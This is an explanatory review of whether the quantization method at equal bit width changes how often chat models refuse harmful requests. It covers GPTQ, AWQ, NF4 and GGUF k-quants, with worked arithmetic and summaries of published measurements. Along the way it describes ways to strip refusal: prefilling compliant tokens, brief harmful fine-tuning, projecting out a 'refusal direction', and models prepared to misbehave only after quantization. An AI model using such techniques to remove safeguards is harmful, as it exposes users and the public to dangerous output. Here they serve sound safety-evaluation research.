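# Does the Quantization Method Affect Refusal at Equal Bit Width? GPTQ, AWQ, bitsandbytes NF4 and GGUF k-quants Compared

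## Refusal, weight quantization and what equal bit width means

Weight quantization means storing the weights of a trained neural network in fewer bits than its developer used. Developers usually release a chat model at 16 bits per weight. People who run one on their own computer mostly use a copy at about four bits, which takes up between a quarter and a third of the memory and answers nearly as well. The common methods for making such a copy are GPTQ, AWQ, bitsandbytes NF4 and the k-quants of the GGUF file format. All of them round the weights, but each produces its own pattern of small errors, so two copies of the same size could differ in how often they refuse a harmful request.

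The possibility matters because the file that testers examine is often not the file that people run. Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, points out that a third party often makes the four-bit copy with a single command, and that usually only its capability is checked afterwards. Kadadekar (2026), in *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, likewise reports that people screen quantized models for answer quality first and run direct safety tests later, if at all. Models that run locally are also widely downloaded. Ollama, a program for running them, lists 114.1 million downloads of Llama 3.1 and 68.5 million of Llama 3.2, though these figures count downloads, not users. On Hugging Face, the main public host for open models, the third-largest source of derivative models is Unsloth, a community account that publishes quantized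 builds, according to a Hugging Face report quoted by Constellation Research. Here, a build is one quantized copy of one model, made with one method, one set of settings and one program, and the original is the 16-bit model from which it was made.

### How chat models learn to refuse

A language model that has only been pretrained continues text and rarely refuses. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) tested Llama-2-7B on 330 harmful instructions and found that 68.6% of the base version's outputs were harmful, compared with none of the chat version's. The difference comes from further training, which usually combines several techniques. In supervised fine-tuning, the model imitates example replies, including some refusals. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), it writes its own replies, and a reward model fitted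 to human preferences scores them. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model and trains on pairs of replies, one preferred and one rejected.

A model writes its reply one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, and Qi and colleagues found that safety training acts mostly on the first few. Llama-2-7B-Chat opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize" on 96.1% of their harmful instructions. These first tokens largely determine whether the rest of the reply is harmful. When the researchers started the base model's reply with "I apologize, but I cannot" and let it continue, its harmful outputs fell from 68.6% to 2.1%. Conversely, chat models that had almost never complied did so more than half the time when their replies started with a few tokens of a harmful answer.

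Their explanation is that training doesn't reward depth. People who write example refusals don't write half a harmful answer and then switch to refusing. And once a model under RLHF has learned to open with a refusal, it rarely produces a harmful opening, so the reward model has almost nothing to penalise.

The worry with quantization is that one or two token choices can decide whether a model refuses. Suppose the original model gives "I" a probability of 0.48 as its first token and "Sure" a probability of 0.46. Under greedy decoding, where the program always takes the most probable token, the reply begins with "I" and probably becomes a refusal. If a rounding error moves 0.02 from "I" to "Sure", the reply begins with "Sure" and probably complies. Requests on which the original is nowhere near the boundary would be unaffected. Small, targeted changes to the weights can certainly do damage.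 Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples, and after six training steps its harmful outputs had risen from 1.5% to 87.9%, with the largest changes again in the first few tokens. Models also differ in how vulnerable they are. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026), a staged form of training suppressed unsafe tokens 2.7 times as strongly as standard DPO at positions 20 to 100 of the reply, so shallow refusal results from the usual training method, and developers can make refusal less shallow by changing it.

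A separate line of evidence comes from inside the model. As a model reads a prompt, each layer computes a long list of numbers, its activations, which one can treat as a point in a space of many dimensions. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, studied 13 open chat models of 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. For each they averaged the activations over 128 harmful instructions, did the same for 128 harmless ones, and subtracted the second average from the first. The result is a vector r, which they call the refusal direction. If r̂ is the same vector at length one, then replacing every activation x by

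x − r̂(r̂ᵀx)

erases whatever part of x lies along that direction. With the direction erased, the models stopped refusing most harmful instructions. With r added instead, they refused harmless ones, including a request for three benefits of yoga.

Editing the weights can make the same erasure permanent with little effect on the model's other abilities. The edit is small, requiring only one simple correction to each matrix that writes into the activations. Rounding also makes small changes to the weights, so it could damage refusal too, but this finding doesn't show how likely that is. Rounding error isn't aimed at the refusal direction, and in a space with thousands of dimensions, an untargeted error should mostly miss any particular direction.

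Later work also suggests that refusal involves more than one direction. According to the summary in *Minionese* (2026), Wollschläger and colleagues found cones of directions that can each control refusal, and Zhao and colleagues separated a direction for recognising harm from a direction for refusing. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compares 11 kinds of refusal and finds a distinct direction for each, although steering along any of them produces much the same trade-off. A single direction is perhaps best seen as a useful way to control refusal that doesn't fully explain it.

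### Rounding in groups

All four methods are forms of post-training quantization, which rounds a trained model's weights without further training. They are also weight-only, meaning that activations stay at 16 bits, or close to it, during computation.

Four bits can distinguish sixteen codes, so each weight has to become one of sixteen values. Sixteen values for an entire model would be hopelessly coarse. The methods therefore cut the weights into groups, short runs of neighbours (some programs call them blocks), and give each group its own set of sixteen. In the common integer version, which Kurt (2026) sets out in *Which Quantization Should I Use?*, the program stores a code q between 0 and 15 for every weight, plus a scale s and an offset m for the group, and recovers the weight as

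ŵ = s·q + m.

In a group whose weights run from −0.30 to 0.45, the offset is −0.30, and the scale is the range divided by the fifteen steps between sixteen values, 0.75/15 = 0.05. A weight of 0.12 lies 8.4 steps above the bottom, so it is rounded to code 8, which decodes to 0.10. The rounding error is −0.02, and no weight in this group can have an error larger than half a step, 0.025.

If one unusually large weight of 1.20 joins the group, the range doubles to 1.50 and the step to 0.10, so every other weight can be off by up to twice as much. With smaller groups, such an outlier affects fewer weights, but each group needs its own scale and perhaps its own offset, which take up space. Kurt gives the usual approximation that the variance of the error is about the square of the step divided by twelve, so halving the step cuts the variance to a quarter. Some formats drop the offset and centre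 the sixteen values near zero.

The four methods differ in how they choose the values or the rounding:

- GPTQ, from Frantar, Ashkboos and colleagues (2022), in *GPTQ*, rounds each layer a column at a time and adjusts the columns still to come, using sample text, so that they compensate for the error already made.
- AWQ, from Lin, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *AWQ*, uses sample text to find the input channels with the largest activations and scales up their weights before rounding, which makes the error on them relatively smaller.
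- NF4, from Dettmers, Pagnoni and colleagues (2023), in *QLoRA*, replaces the evenly spaced values with sixteen fixed levels that suit normally distributed weights, and needs no sample text.
- The k-quants of llama.cpp, a widely used program for running models locally, nest small blocks inside larger ones, quantize the scales as well as the weights, and in many builds give some parts of the model more bits than others.

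Such sample text is called calibration data. NF4 also appeals to researchers because it is one of the two bitsandbytes options that come with Hugging Face's Transformers library. *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models* (Abbas, Zia and Windridge, 2026) describes these options as the default in evaluation pipelines that use the library. But people who run models at home mostly use GGUF builds, so we may learn little from a study of NF4 about the file a typical user runs.

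### Four bits is not one size

The label "4-bit" counts only the codes. The honest figure is bits per weight, which also counts the scales and offsets:

bits per weight = 4 + (bits of scale and offset per group) / (weights per group).

The number of bits per weight in a 4-bit integer format depends on the group size and on what is stored for each group. With groups of 128 weights and one 16-bit scale per group, the total is 4 + 16/128 = 4.125 bits per weight. Adding a 16-bit offset per group raises it to 4.25. With the same scale and offset, groups of 64 add 32/64 = 0.5 bits per weight, for a total of 4.50, and groups of 32 add a whole bit, for a total of 5.00. GPTQ and AWQ can both write formats of this sort, so the name of the method does not determine the model's size.

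NF4 uses blocks of 64 weights with one 32-bit scale each, which again comes to 4.50 bits per weight. Dettmers and colleagues reduce this with double quantization, which rounds the scales to 8 bits and keeps one 32-bit scale for every 256 of them. The overhead is then 8/64 + 32/(64 × 256) = 0.127 bits per weight, and the total is about 4.13. This saves roughly 3 GB on a model of 65 billion parameters. Double quantization is optional, so readers can't tell the exact size from a paper that reports only "NF4".

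Q4_K is a k-quant format that stores weights in groups of 256. *Explanation of the new k-quant methods* describes each group as eight blocks of 32 weights, where each block has a 6-bit scale and a 6-bit minimum, which serves as the offset. Modular's documentation for *block_Q4_K* lists 128 bytes for the codes, 12 for the scales and minimums, and 4 for two 16-bit factors that apply to all 256 weights. The total is 144 bytes, or 1,152 bits, which is 4.50 bits per weight.

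Q4_K_M is a recipe for a whole file. It stores many matrices as Q4_K and others at higher precision, so its average bits per weight depends on the model. The notes to llama.cpp's *quantize* tool list 4.89 for Llama-3.1-8B, and an older copy lists 4.84 for Llama 2 7B and 4.83 for the 13B model. Kaya measured a higher average, 5.00, in builds of two 3B models, probably because the word embedding table takes up a larger share of a small model. Kurt lists about 4.5 for Q4_K_M, which fits the Q4_K type but is too low for the finished file.

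| Format | Storage for scales and offsets | Bits per weight |
|---|---|---|
| Integer, groups of 128, scale only | 16 bits per 128 weights | 4.13 |
| Integer, groups of 128, scale and offset | 32 bits per 128 weights | 4.25 |
| Integer, groups of 64, scale and offset | 32 bits per 64 weights | 4.50 |
| Integer, groups of 32, scale and offset | 32 bits per 32 weights | 5.00 |
| NF4, blocks of 64, double quantization | 8 bits per 64 weights, plus 32 per 16,384 | 4.13 |
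| NF4, blocks of 64 | 32 bits per 64 weights | 4.50 |
| Q4_K | 128 bits per 256 weights | 4.50 |
| Q4_K_M, whole file | varies with the model | 4.83 to 5.00 |

For a model with eight billion weights, the last column also gives the size in gigabytes. The largest entry is about a fifth bigger than the smallest, so if a Q4_K_M build refuses more reliably than a GPTQ build with groups of 128, the extra storage alone could explain the difference.

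The rows are also not directly comparable because most cover only the matrices that the method rounds, while the Q4_K_M row covers everything in the file. If a program rounds 90% of a model's weights to 4.13 bits and leaves the rest at 16 bits, the file averages 5.3 bits per weight, more than any Q4_K_M build above.

### What a fair comparison holds fixed

Quantization methods can be compared at equal bits per weight. Kaya used mlx-lm, a program for running models on Apple computers, to make GPTQ and AWQ builds in the same format that mlx-lm uses for plain rounding, at 4.50 bits per weight, so the builds differed only in the choice of values. For Q4_K_M, at 5.00 bits, the natural comparison was an integer build with groups of 32.

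Both builds must also come from the same original, which may not be the case when different people uploaded the files. The runtime, the program that loads a build, formats the prompt and generates the reply, is harder to control. GGUF builds normally run in llama.cpp, while GPTQ, AWQ and NF4 builds run in other programs. These programs do not perform identical arithmetic. For instance, Kurt notes that some of llama.cpp's routines briefly round the activations to 8 bits as well. If the builds cannot all run in one runtime, the next best option is to compare each build with a 16-bit original running in the same program as that build, as Kaya did for llama.cpp.

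Prompt format can have a large effect on refusal. Chat prompts put special markers around the user's request and often begin with a system prompt, a standing instruction. After Arditi and colleagues edited the refusal direction out of Llama-2 7B, the model complied with 22.6% of harmful requests with its default system prompt and 79.9% without it. Two runtimes that use different default system prompts could therefore produce a large gap in refusal from identical weights.

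Decoding settings can also change the label a reply receives. If the program samples tokens at random instead of taking the most probable one, labels can change even without quantization. Two sampled runs of the same 16-bit weights received different labels on 15.1% of prompts for one of Kaya's models and 18.9% for another. The cap on reply length also varies, from 64 tokens in the study by Abbas and colleagues to 512 in the study by Arditi and colleagues. If a reply opens with a warning and then complies, a low cap can cut it off early and make it look like a refusal.

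Labelling comes last. Some researchers search replies for phrases such as "I'm sorry"; others use a judge, a language model that reads the reply and labels it. Abbas and colleagues treat any measured change as the true change plus a change in the instrument's error. An instrument can create a false difference only if its errors depend on the build, though equal errors on both builds can still shrink a real one. One model family in their study wrote its refusals with a curly apostrophe, which their first list of phrases did not match. If rounding made such a model switch from "I can't" to "I cannot", that list would record a rise in refusal when only the wording had changed.

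### Rates, shift and churn

The refusal rate is the share of harmful requests that a model declines. Over-refusal is declining a harmless request, and researchers measure it on sets such as the 250 safe prompts of XSTest, many of which sound dangerous. Both measures are needed because a model that declined every request would have a perfect refusal rate.

Two further numbers compare a build with its original on the same prompts. Suppose that out of n prompts the build loses b refusals that the original gave, and gains c refusals where the original complied. Then

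shift = (c − b)/n and churn = (b + c)/n.

The shift is the change in the rate, in percentage points. Churn is the share of prompts whose label differs, in either direction. It can also be measured between two builds of the same model.

Suppose the original model refuses 80 of 100 harmful requests. The four-bit build complies with five of those 80 and refuses five of the 20 that the original complied with. Ten labels have changed, so churn is 10%. The build still refuses 80 requests, so the shift is zero. If all ten changes had been from refusal to compliance, churn would still be 10%, but the refusal rate would have dropped to 70%, a shift of −10 points.

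Changes that mostly cancel are common in practice. Kaya made 8-bit builds of three small chat models, which predict ordinary text almost exactly as well as their originals, and tested them by starting each reply with the first eight tokens of a compliant one. The judge's label changed on 9.6%, 10.1% and 3.0% of the 562 requests, but the rate of harmful replies changed by +0.7, −1.2 and −1.2 points, none distinguishable from zero. Greedy decoding seems to be responsible, because many replies are close to the boundary and a tiny early disturbance can push them to either side.

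High churn is therefore weak evidence that a method harms refusal, and a small shift may be noise too. Kaya and Abbas et al. both use the exact McNemar test, which takes only the prompts whose label changed and tests whether they split more unevenly between the two directions than coin tosses would. If the ten changes in the example split eight to two, the refusal rate shifts by six points, but ten fair coin tosses would split at least that unevenly about 11% of the time. They would split ten to nil only 0.2% of the time. With only 100 prompts, the test might well miss a difference of several points in refusal rate between two methods.

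## Rounding without calibration data: round-to-nearest and bitsandbytes NF4

Round-to-nearest is the simplest way to quantize a model to four bits. It defines a set of allowed values for each group of weights and rounds each weight to the closest one, using only the weights themselves.

In the symmetric version the grid is centred on zero and reaches as far as the largest absolute weight in the group:

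s = max|w| / 7, q = round(w/s), ŵ = s·q.

The codes q run from −7 to 7, so one of the sixteen goes unused, and zero is always an allowed value. The affine version is the integer format from the previous section, with its grid fitted to the range of the weights:

s = (max w − min w) / 15, q = round((w − min w)/s), ŵ = s·q + min w.

Affine quantization uses all sixteen codes, but zero may fall between two allowed values. Kaya tested mlx-lm's default 4-bit build, which uses affine quantization with groups of 64 weights.

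Both grids are evenly spaced, which suits trained weights poorly because most of them lie close to zero. *Bits or permutations?* (2026), which applies symmetric rounding to small models in groups of 64, reports that about 16% of the weights become exactly zero at 4 bits. Only a handful of weights round to the outer codes.

### How NF4 places its levels

NF4 (4-bit NormalFloat) assumes that weights follow a normal distribution centred on zero. Dettmers and colleagues checked this on LLaMA 7B by testing the weights of each hidden unit for normality. At a 5% significance threshold, 7.5% of units failed, only slightly more than chance would produce.

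If the shape of the distribution is known, its quantiles (the points that cut it into slices of equal probability) are known too, and nobody has to estimate them from the model. With Q as the quantile function of the standard normal distribution and k = 4 bits, the basic recipe puts each level midway between two neighbouring quantiles,

qᵢ = ½ [Q(i/(2ᵏ + 1)) + Q((i + 1)/(2ᵏ + 1))],

and then rescales the whole set to run from −1 to 1. A symmetric set of sixteen levels has no exact zero, which Dettmers and colleagues wanted so that padding and other zero entries would survive without error. They therefore built the two sides separately, with eight levels on the negative side and nine on the positive side, each including zero, and dropped the duplicate. To three decimals, the result is

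−1, −0.696, −0.525, −0.395, −0.284, −0.185, −0.091, 0, 0.080, 0.161, 0.246, 0.338, 0.441, 0.563, 0.723, 1.

To round a group of 64 weights, the program divides each by s, the largest absolute weight in the group, and stores the code of the nearest level. *LQ-LoRA* (2023) writes this as

cⱼ = argminᵢ |qᵢ − wⱼ/s|.

NF4 still rounds to nearest, but on an uneven grid. Its levels are 0.08 to 0.09 apart around zero and 0.30 apart at the negative end, while the symmetric uniform grid has gaps of 0.143 throughout. In a group of 64 normally distributed weights, the largest typically lies about 2.55 standard deviations from zero. The uniform grid would round about 14% of those weights to zero, and NF4 about 9%.

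Double quantization also rounds the scales. Because the scales are all positive, the program first subtracts their mean to centre the 8-bit values on zero. The rounding error in a group's scale slightly stretches or shrinks the group's whole grid by the same factor, so its largest weight no longer decodes exactly.

Dettmers and colleagues compared the formats by perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. Averaged over models of 125 million to 13 billion parameters, perplexity was 34.34 with evenly spaced 4-bit integers and 27.41 with NF4 and double quantization. That is a sizeable improvement in prediction, but perplexity doesn't measure whether a chat model still refuses.

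### Eight weights on three grids

This example uses a group of eight weights in which the last, 0.70, is an outlier. Real groups are larger, but the arithmetic is the same. The symmetric grid has a step of 0.70/7 = 0.10, and the affine grid has a step of 0.91/15 = 0.061. The NF4 levels are the list above multiplied by 0.70. Each cell gives the decoded value, with the rounding error in brackets.

| Weight | Symmetric | Affine | NF4 |
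|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 0.000 (−0.040) | 0.033 (−0.007) | 0.056 (+0.016) |
| −0.12 | −0.100 (+0.020) | −0.149 (−0.029) | −0.129 (−0.009) |
| 0.07 | 0.100 (+0.030) | 0.093 (+0.023) | 0.056 (−0.014) |
| −0.03 | 0.000 (+0.030) | −0.028 (+0.002) | 0.000 (+0.030) |
| 0.16 | 0.200 (+0.040) | 0.154 (−0.006) | 0.172 (+0.012) |
| −0.21 | −0.200 (+0.010) | −0.210 (0) | −0.199 (+0.011) |
| 0.09 | 0.100 (+0.010) | 0.093 (+0.003) | 0.113 (+0.023) |
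| 0.70 | 0.700 (0) | 0.700 (0) | 0.700 (0) |
| Root mean square error | 0.026 | 0.014 | 0.017 |

NF4's total squared error is about 40% of the symmetric grid's. The affine grid's error is lower still, but mainly because the only outlier is positive, so the grid can stop at −0.21 on the negative side. With a second outlier at −0.70, the affine step would grow to 0.093 and most of the advantage would disappear.

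NF4 can also be less accurate than the uniform grid. A weight of 0.60 in this group would fall exactly on a level of the symmetric grid, but the nearest NF4 level is 0.506. The square of that −0.094 error would exceed the sum of the symmetric grid's squared errors in the table. NF4 keeps errors small for the many weights near zero by allowing large errors on a few big weights.

### What a smaller group buys

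If we split the eight weights into two groups of four, the first four no longer share a scale with the outlier. Their largest absolute value is 0.12, so the symmetric step falls from 0.10 to 0.017 and their errors nearly vanish. The errors in the outlier's group don't change. Over all eight weights, the root mean square error drops from 0.026 to 0.015 on the symmetric grid and from 0.017 to 0.010 with NF4.

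Each additional group needs its own scale, so halving NF4's groups from 64 weights to 32 raises the storage for scales from 0.50 to 1.00 bits per weight, or from 0.127 to 0.254 with double quantization.

The example overstates the benefit of small groups, because one in eight of its weights is an outlier. If the weights are normally distributed, the largest of 32 typically lies about 2.30 standard deviations from the mean, compared with 2.55 for the largest of 64. Halving the group size therefore shrinks the step by only a tenth and the variance of the error by about a fifth. Kaya's affine builds fit this fairly well. With groups of 32 instead of 64, they lost 25% to 32% less likelihood on the original model's own harmless replies. Kaya also tested whether refusal improves along with likelihood.

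### Why any effect on refusal is incidental

Round-to-nearest and NF4 use no prompts and don't run the model, so they can't measure which weights matter for refusal, arithmetic or French. Changing the group size or the grid to protect refusal would alter the rounding errors throughout the model, and nothing in the procedure would show whether refusal had improved. For the same reason, these methods can't target refusal for larger errors. A small weight that shares a group with an outlier loses precision regardless of what it does in the model.

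That doesn't mean refusal is safe. *Bits or permutations?* notes that rounding error, unlike random noise, is a deterministic function of the weights. Two people who make an NF4 build from the same original with the same settings get the same errors, and presumably the same shift in refusal, so a bad result for one popular model would affect everyone who loads it this way. We can't tell the direction of the shift from the method alone. The shift is also not always incidental, since Kaya notes that an attacker can prepare a model that behaves well at full precision and misbehaves once someone rounds it.

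### Refusal measurements on NF4 builds

Abbas and colleagues provide the most detailed measurements. They tested eight chat models of 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters at 16 bits, in bitsandbytes' 8-bit format LLM.int8(), and in NF4. They sent each version the 520 harmful requests of AdvBench, a standard set of short, direct instructions, and used greedy decoding. The table shows the change from 16 bits to NF4, measured with their corrected phrase detector.

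| Model | Shift in refusal rate (points) | Churn (%) |
|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2-135M | −4.0 | 4.4 |
| SmolLM2-360M | −9.8 | 11.0 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | +1.0 | 5.2 |
| Gemma-3-1B | −6.2 | 17.7 |
| TinyLlama-1.1B | +1.2 | 2.7 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | −0.4 | 0.8 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | −0.8 | 0.8 |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | −18.5 | 28.1 |

Only the four largest drops are statistically significant. Averaged over the eight models, refusal fell by 4.7 points. After human labels were used to correct for the detector's mistakes, the drop was 3.6 points (95% interval 2.8 to 4.4), and harmful compliance rose by 2.6 points. The interval is too narrow because it assumes that the detectors err equally often on 16-bit and NF4 replies, and the sample of 100 hand-labelled replies was too small to test that well.

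The drop was uneven across models. The three SmolLM2 models account for 86% of the pooled drop, and SmolLM2-1.7B alone accounts for about half. The other five models lost one point on average. Small size can't be the whole explanation, since SmolLM2-1.7B is the largest of the eight. Short replies don't explain its result either, since the drop was 18.8 points with a cap of 256 tokens instead of 64. Under LLM.int8(), the same model refused 10.2 points more often than the original. Its refusal rate seems easy to disturb, and the direction of the change seems to depend on the disturbance. However, LLM.int8() differs from NF4 in more than bit width. It also rounds activations, and its replies depend on which other prompts share a batch. NF4 is almost unaffected by batching, and rearranging the batch changed at most 0.4% of its answers in a multiple-choice test.

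AdvBench isn't very informative about a model that already refuses nearly all of its requests. Qwen2.5-1.5B refused 99.8% of them at 16 bits, and that rate barely changed in NF4, yet its over-refusal on XSTest's safe prompts fell by 15.2 percentage points. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, over-refusal rose by 22.4 points while refusal of harmful requests rose by one point. Across all eight models, over-refusal barely changed, from 18.6% to 19.1%, because large increases and decreases cancelled out.

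The second set of measurements comes from Prosvirnin, Minchenkov and colleagues (2026), in *Silent Alarm*. The quantizer, labelled "INT4" in their tables, was bitsandbytes NF4 with double quantization. They tested six models of 1.7 to 9 billion parameters on the 313 forbidden prompts of StrongREJECT and on 320 safe prompts with alarming wording, again with greedy decoding. They counted refusals by pattern matching on the start of each reply and used a grader model to score harm.

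| Model | Refusal, 16-bit → NF4 (%) | Harmful replies, 16-bit → NF4 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 38.3 → 40.3 | 20.4 → 18.8 |
| Qwen3-4B | 70.6 → 72.8 | 4.8 → 4.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 75.4 → 78.9 | 6.7 → 5.4 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 95.8 → 96.2 | 2.2 → 2.2 |
| Qwen3-4B, refusal direction removed | 0.0 → 0.0 | 90.4 → 87.5 |
| Qwen3-4B, extra safety training | 0.0 → 0.0 | 34.5 → 32.9 |

The share of harmful replies did not rise in any of the six, and over-refusal changed by at most one point. The zero for the safety-trained model is an artefact, because the model opens every answer to a dangerous prompt by explaining that the request is illegal, and the pattern search doesn't count that as a refusal. The small rises in refusal may be noise. The largest, 3.5 points for Qwen3-8B, is a net gain of 11 refusals. It would be significant on a McNemar test only if no more than 25 of the 313 labels (8%) had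 changed, and that much change is quite ordinary for a four-bit build.

Prosvirnin and colleagues are more worried than these figures suggest, because their main measurement is internal. Before the model writes anything, they read out which words its activations favour and measure how well danger-related words separate harmful prompts from safe ones. For Qwen3-1.7B, NF4 lowered the probability of ranking a harmful prompt above a safe one from 0.895 to about 0.854. In all three standard Qwen3 models, compliance words also shifted somewhat towards the dangerous prompts. They call growing compliance the main vulnerability of quantized models, but their behavioural results don't show it, at least on direct requests. They also concede that a change in the style of refusals could produce part of the signal. The signal may be an early warning of a weakness that only jailbreaks would expose, but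 it isn't a measured loss of refusal.

Across the two studies, NF4 clearly reduced refusal in some very small models and had no visible effect on larger models from other families. The studies used different prompts and detectors, so comparing them can't show whether size or training explains the difference. Training seems the more likely explanation, because Qwen2.5-1.5B and SmolLM2-1.7B are close in size but behaved very differently.

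### Missing comparisons with the other methods

Neither study built a GPTQ, AWQ or k-quant version of the same models, so neither can show whether NF4 is better or worse for refusal than those methods. The studies that compare methods mostly leave out NF4. Kadadekar covers GGUF, AWQ and GPTQ, and Kaya covers mlx-lm and llama.cpp builds but not bitsandbytes.

Direct comparisons of NF4 with the other three methods, on the same models and prompts, are very few at best, and inconsistent labels make them look more common than they are. "INT4" means NF4 in *Silent Alarm* but AWQ in *The Joint Effect of Quantization and Sampling Temperature on LLM Safety Alignment* (Prasad and Pal, 2026). *Jagged Robustness* (2026) compares AWQ with a build labelled INT4 on Qwen3-4B, including on a refusal benchmark, but that label alone doesn't identify the quantizer. Comparing the SmolLM2 result with an AWQ result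 from another study would mix the effect of the method with the effects of the model, the prompts and the detector.

### QLoRA results include fine-tuning

NF4 comes from the QLoRA paper, and some authors use the two names as if they were interchangeable. Le, in *Unveiling AI Safety in Fine-tuning Quantized Model*, lists "4-bit QLoRA" among aggressive quantization schemes that can substantially degrade safety. But QLoRA is a way of fine-tuning. It freezes the NF4 weights and trains small additional matrices, called adapters, at 16 bits. For an input X, a layer then computes

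Y = X·Ŵ + X·L₁·L₂,

where Ŵ holds the decoded NF4 weights and L₁ and L₂ are the trained adapters. A change in refusal could come from either term.

The adapters may well matter more. Fine-tuning can destroy refusal within a few steps even at full precision, as Qi and colleagues showed with 100 harmful examples. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) tried to separate the effect of new training content from that of the mechanics of fine-tuning, which include quantization and adapters. With self-generated training data, safety first improved and eventually fell slightly below its starting point. It fell much further with new data. The paper attributes the loss mainly to the content or format of the data.

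Fine-tuning can also hide damage from rounding. Dettmers and colleagues found that adapters trained on top of NF4 recovered the accuracy of 16-bit fine-tuning, averaging 53.1% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, compared with 53.0% for the 16-bit models. If the training data contain refusals, the adapters might also restore refusal behavior that rounding had weakened. To isolate the effect of NF4, a researcher has to compare the NF4 model without adapters to the original, or compare a QLoRA model to a 16-bit model fine-tuned on the same data in the same way.

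## GPTQ and AWQ: using sample text to choose the rounding

A layer multiplies each weight by an input, and some inputs are much larger than others. A rounding error of 0.02 can change the layer's output a lot if the weight's input is large, but hardly changes it if the input stays near zero. Round-to-nearest and NF4 ignore this difference and treat all errors of the same size as equally bad. GPTQ and AWQ account for it by running calibration data through the original model, recording the inputs to each layer, and choosing a rounding to keep the change in the layer's output small.

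### What GPTQ minimizes

GPTQ works on one layer at a time. Let W be the layer's weight matrix and let X hold its inputs, with one column for each token of calibration text. GPTQ looks for quantized weights Ŵ that minimize

‖WX − ŴX‖²,

the squared difference between the original and the quantized outputs, summed over all the calibration tokens. Frantar and colleagues used 128 passages of 2,048 tokens each, about 262,000 tokens in total, from C4, a collection of crawled web pages. They quantized the model from front to back and computed the inputs to each block of layers with the earlier blocks already rounded, so that X matched what the layer would receive in the finished model.

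Each row of W produces one output, so the problem splits into a separate one for each row. If w is a row and δ = ŵ − w is the change to it, the squared error is

‖δX‖² = δXXᵀδᵀ = ½ δHδᵀ, where H = 2XXᵀ.

H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the error. Its diagonal entries measure how large each input is, and its other entries measure how strongly two inputs rise and fall together. H depends only on the inputs, so it is the same for every row of the layer's weight matrix.

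### Moving the error to the remaining weights

Suppose GPTQ rounds weight q of a row, which causes an error e = quant(w_q) − w_q. The weights it has not yet rounded are still free to move. The best move is the δ that minimizes ½ δHδᵀ subject to δ_q = e. With a Lagrange multiplier μ for the constraint, the minimum satisfies

Hδᵀ = μu_q,

where u_q is the vector with a one in position q and zeros elsewhere. Multiplying by H⁻¹ shows that δᵀ is μ times column q of H⁻¹. Its entry in position q has to equal e, so μ = e/[H⁻¹]_qq, and

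δᵀ = e · (H⁻¹)_{:,q} / [H⁻¹]_qq.

This is the GPTQ update, and it leaves a squared error of e²/(2[H⁻¹]_qq). GPTQ then fixes weight q, deletes its row and column from H, and repeats the update for the next weight. If two inputs usually rise together, the update moves the second input's weight in the opposite direction to the rounding error in the first input's weight, but it leaves the second weight unchanged if the two inputs are uncorrelated with each other and with the rest.

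### Two correlated inputs

Take a row with two weights, 0.14 and 0.23, and a grid with a step of 0.10. Both inputs have a mean square of 1 over the calibration text, and the mean of their product is 0.8, so they are usually large at the same time. If the two weights end up with errors e₁ and e₂, the mean squared output error is

e₁² + e₂² + 1.6·e₁e₂.

Round-to-nearest gives 0.10 and 0.20, with errors of −0.04 and −0.03. These errors add up because they have the same sign and the inputs rise together. The output error is 0.00442.

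GPTQ also rounds the first weight to 0.10. For this H, the ratio in the update is −0.8, so the second weight moves by −0.8 × −0.04 = +0.032, from 0.23 to 0.262. The nearest allowed value is now 0.30 instead of 0.20. The final errors are −0.04 and +0.07. They mostly cancel in the output, so the output error falls to 0.00202.

The output error has dropped by more than half, but the weights are further from the originals, with a summed squared error of 0.0065 compared with 0.0025 for round-to-nearest. GPTQ makes larger errors in the weights to get smaller errors in the output. This only works on inputs that are correlated in the same way as those in the calibration text.

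Chen, Shabanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of LLM Quantization*, proved that GPTQ, when it takes the columns in reverse order, is the same as Babai's nearest plane algorithm, a 1986 method for finding a grid point close to a given target. GPTQ's output error therefore has an upper limit. In this example the limit is 0.0034 whatever the two weights are, while the error from round-to-nearest can reach 0.0090. The limit no longer holds if an update pushes a weight beyond the end of the sixteen-value grid, because the program then has to clip it.

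### Column order, damping and lazy batches

GPTQ never changes a weight after rounding it, so the order of rounding can affect the error. If we round the second weight first, it becomes 0.20. The first weight then moves from 0.14 to 0.164 and rounds to 0.20, which gives an output error of 0.00162. That happens to be the lowest error among the four combinations of neighbouring grid values, and the usual left-to-right order gave a higher one.

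An earlier method, Optimal Brain Quantization, chose the rounding order separately for each row, always picking the weight whose rounding would add the least error. This is slow because every row needs its own sequence of inverse matrices. Frantar and colleagues found that a fixed order did nearly as well on large layers. GPTQ therefore uses the same order for all rows, so it computes each inverse once per column instead of once per weight. This reduces the computation for large models by several orders of magnitude.

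A later option, usually called act-order, rounds the columns with the largest diagonal entries in H first. *Dual Precision Quantization for Efficient and Accurate Deep Neural Networks Inference* (2025) explains that the most important columns should go first because columns rounded early end up with less error, since many others can still compensate. The order can determine whether GPTQ improves on round-to-nearest. In the tests by Lin and colleagues, the original LLaMA-7B had a perplexity of 5.68. At four bits with groups of 128, round-to-nearest raised it to 5.96, GPTQ without reordering to 6.22, and GPTQ with reordering to 5.83. For Llama-2-13B, the three methods were within 0.01 of each other. *The Agentic Researcher* (2026), a guide to AI-assisted research, describes an AI agent's comparison of seven orderings across five model families, in which the size of the effect varied by a factor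 of more than 100. A refusal study that reports only "GPTQ, 4-bit" therefore leaves out a setting whose effect may be large or absent, depending on the model.

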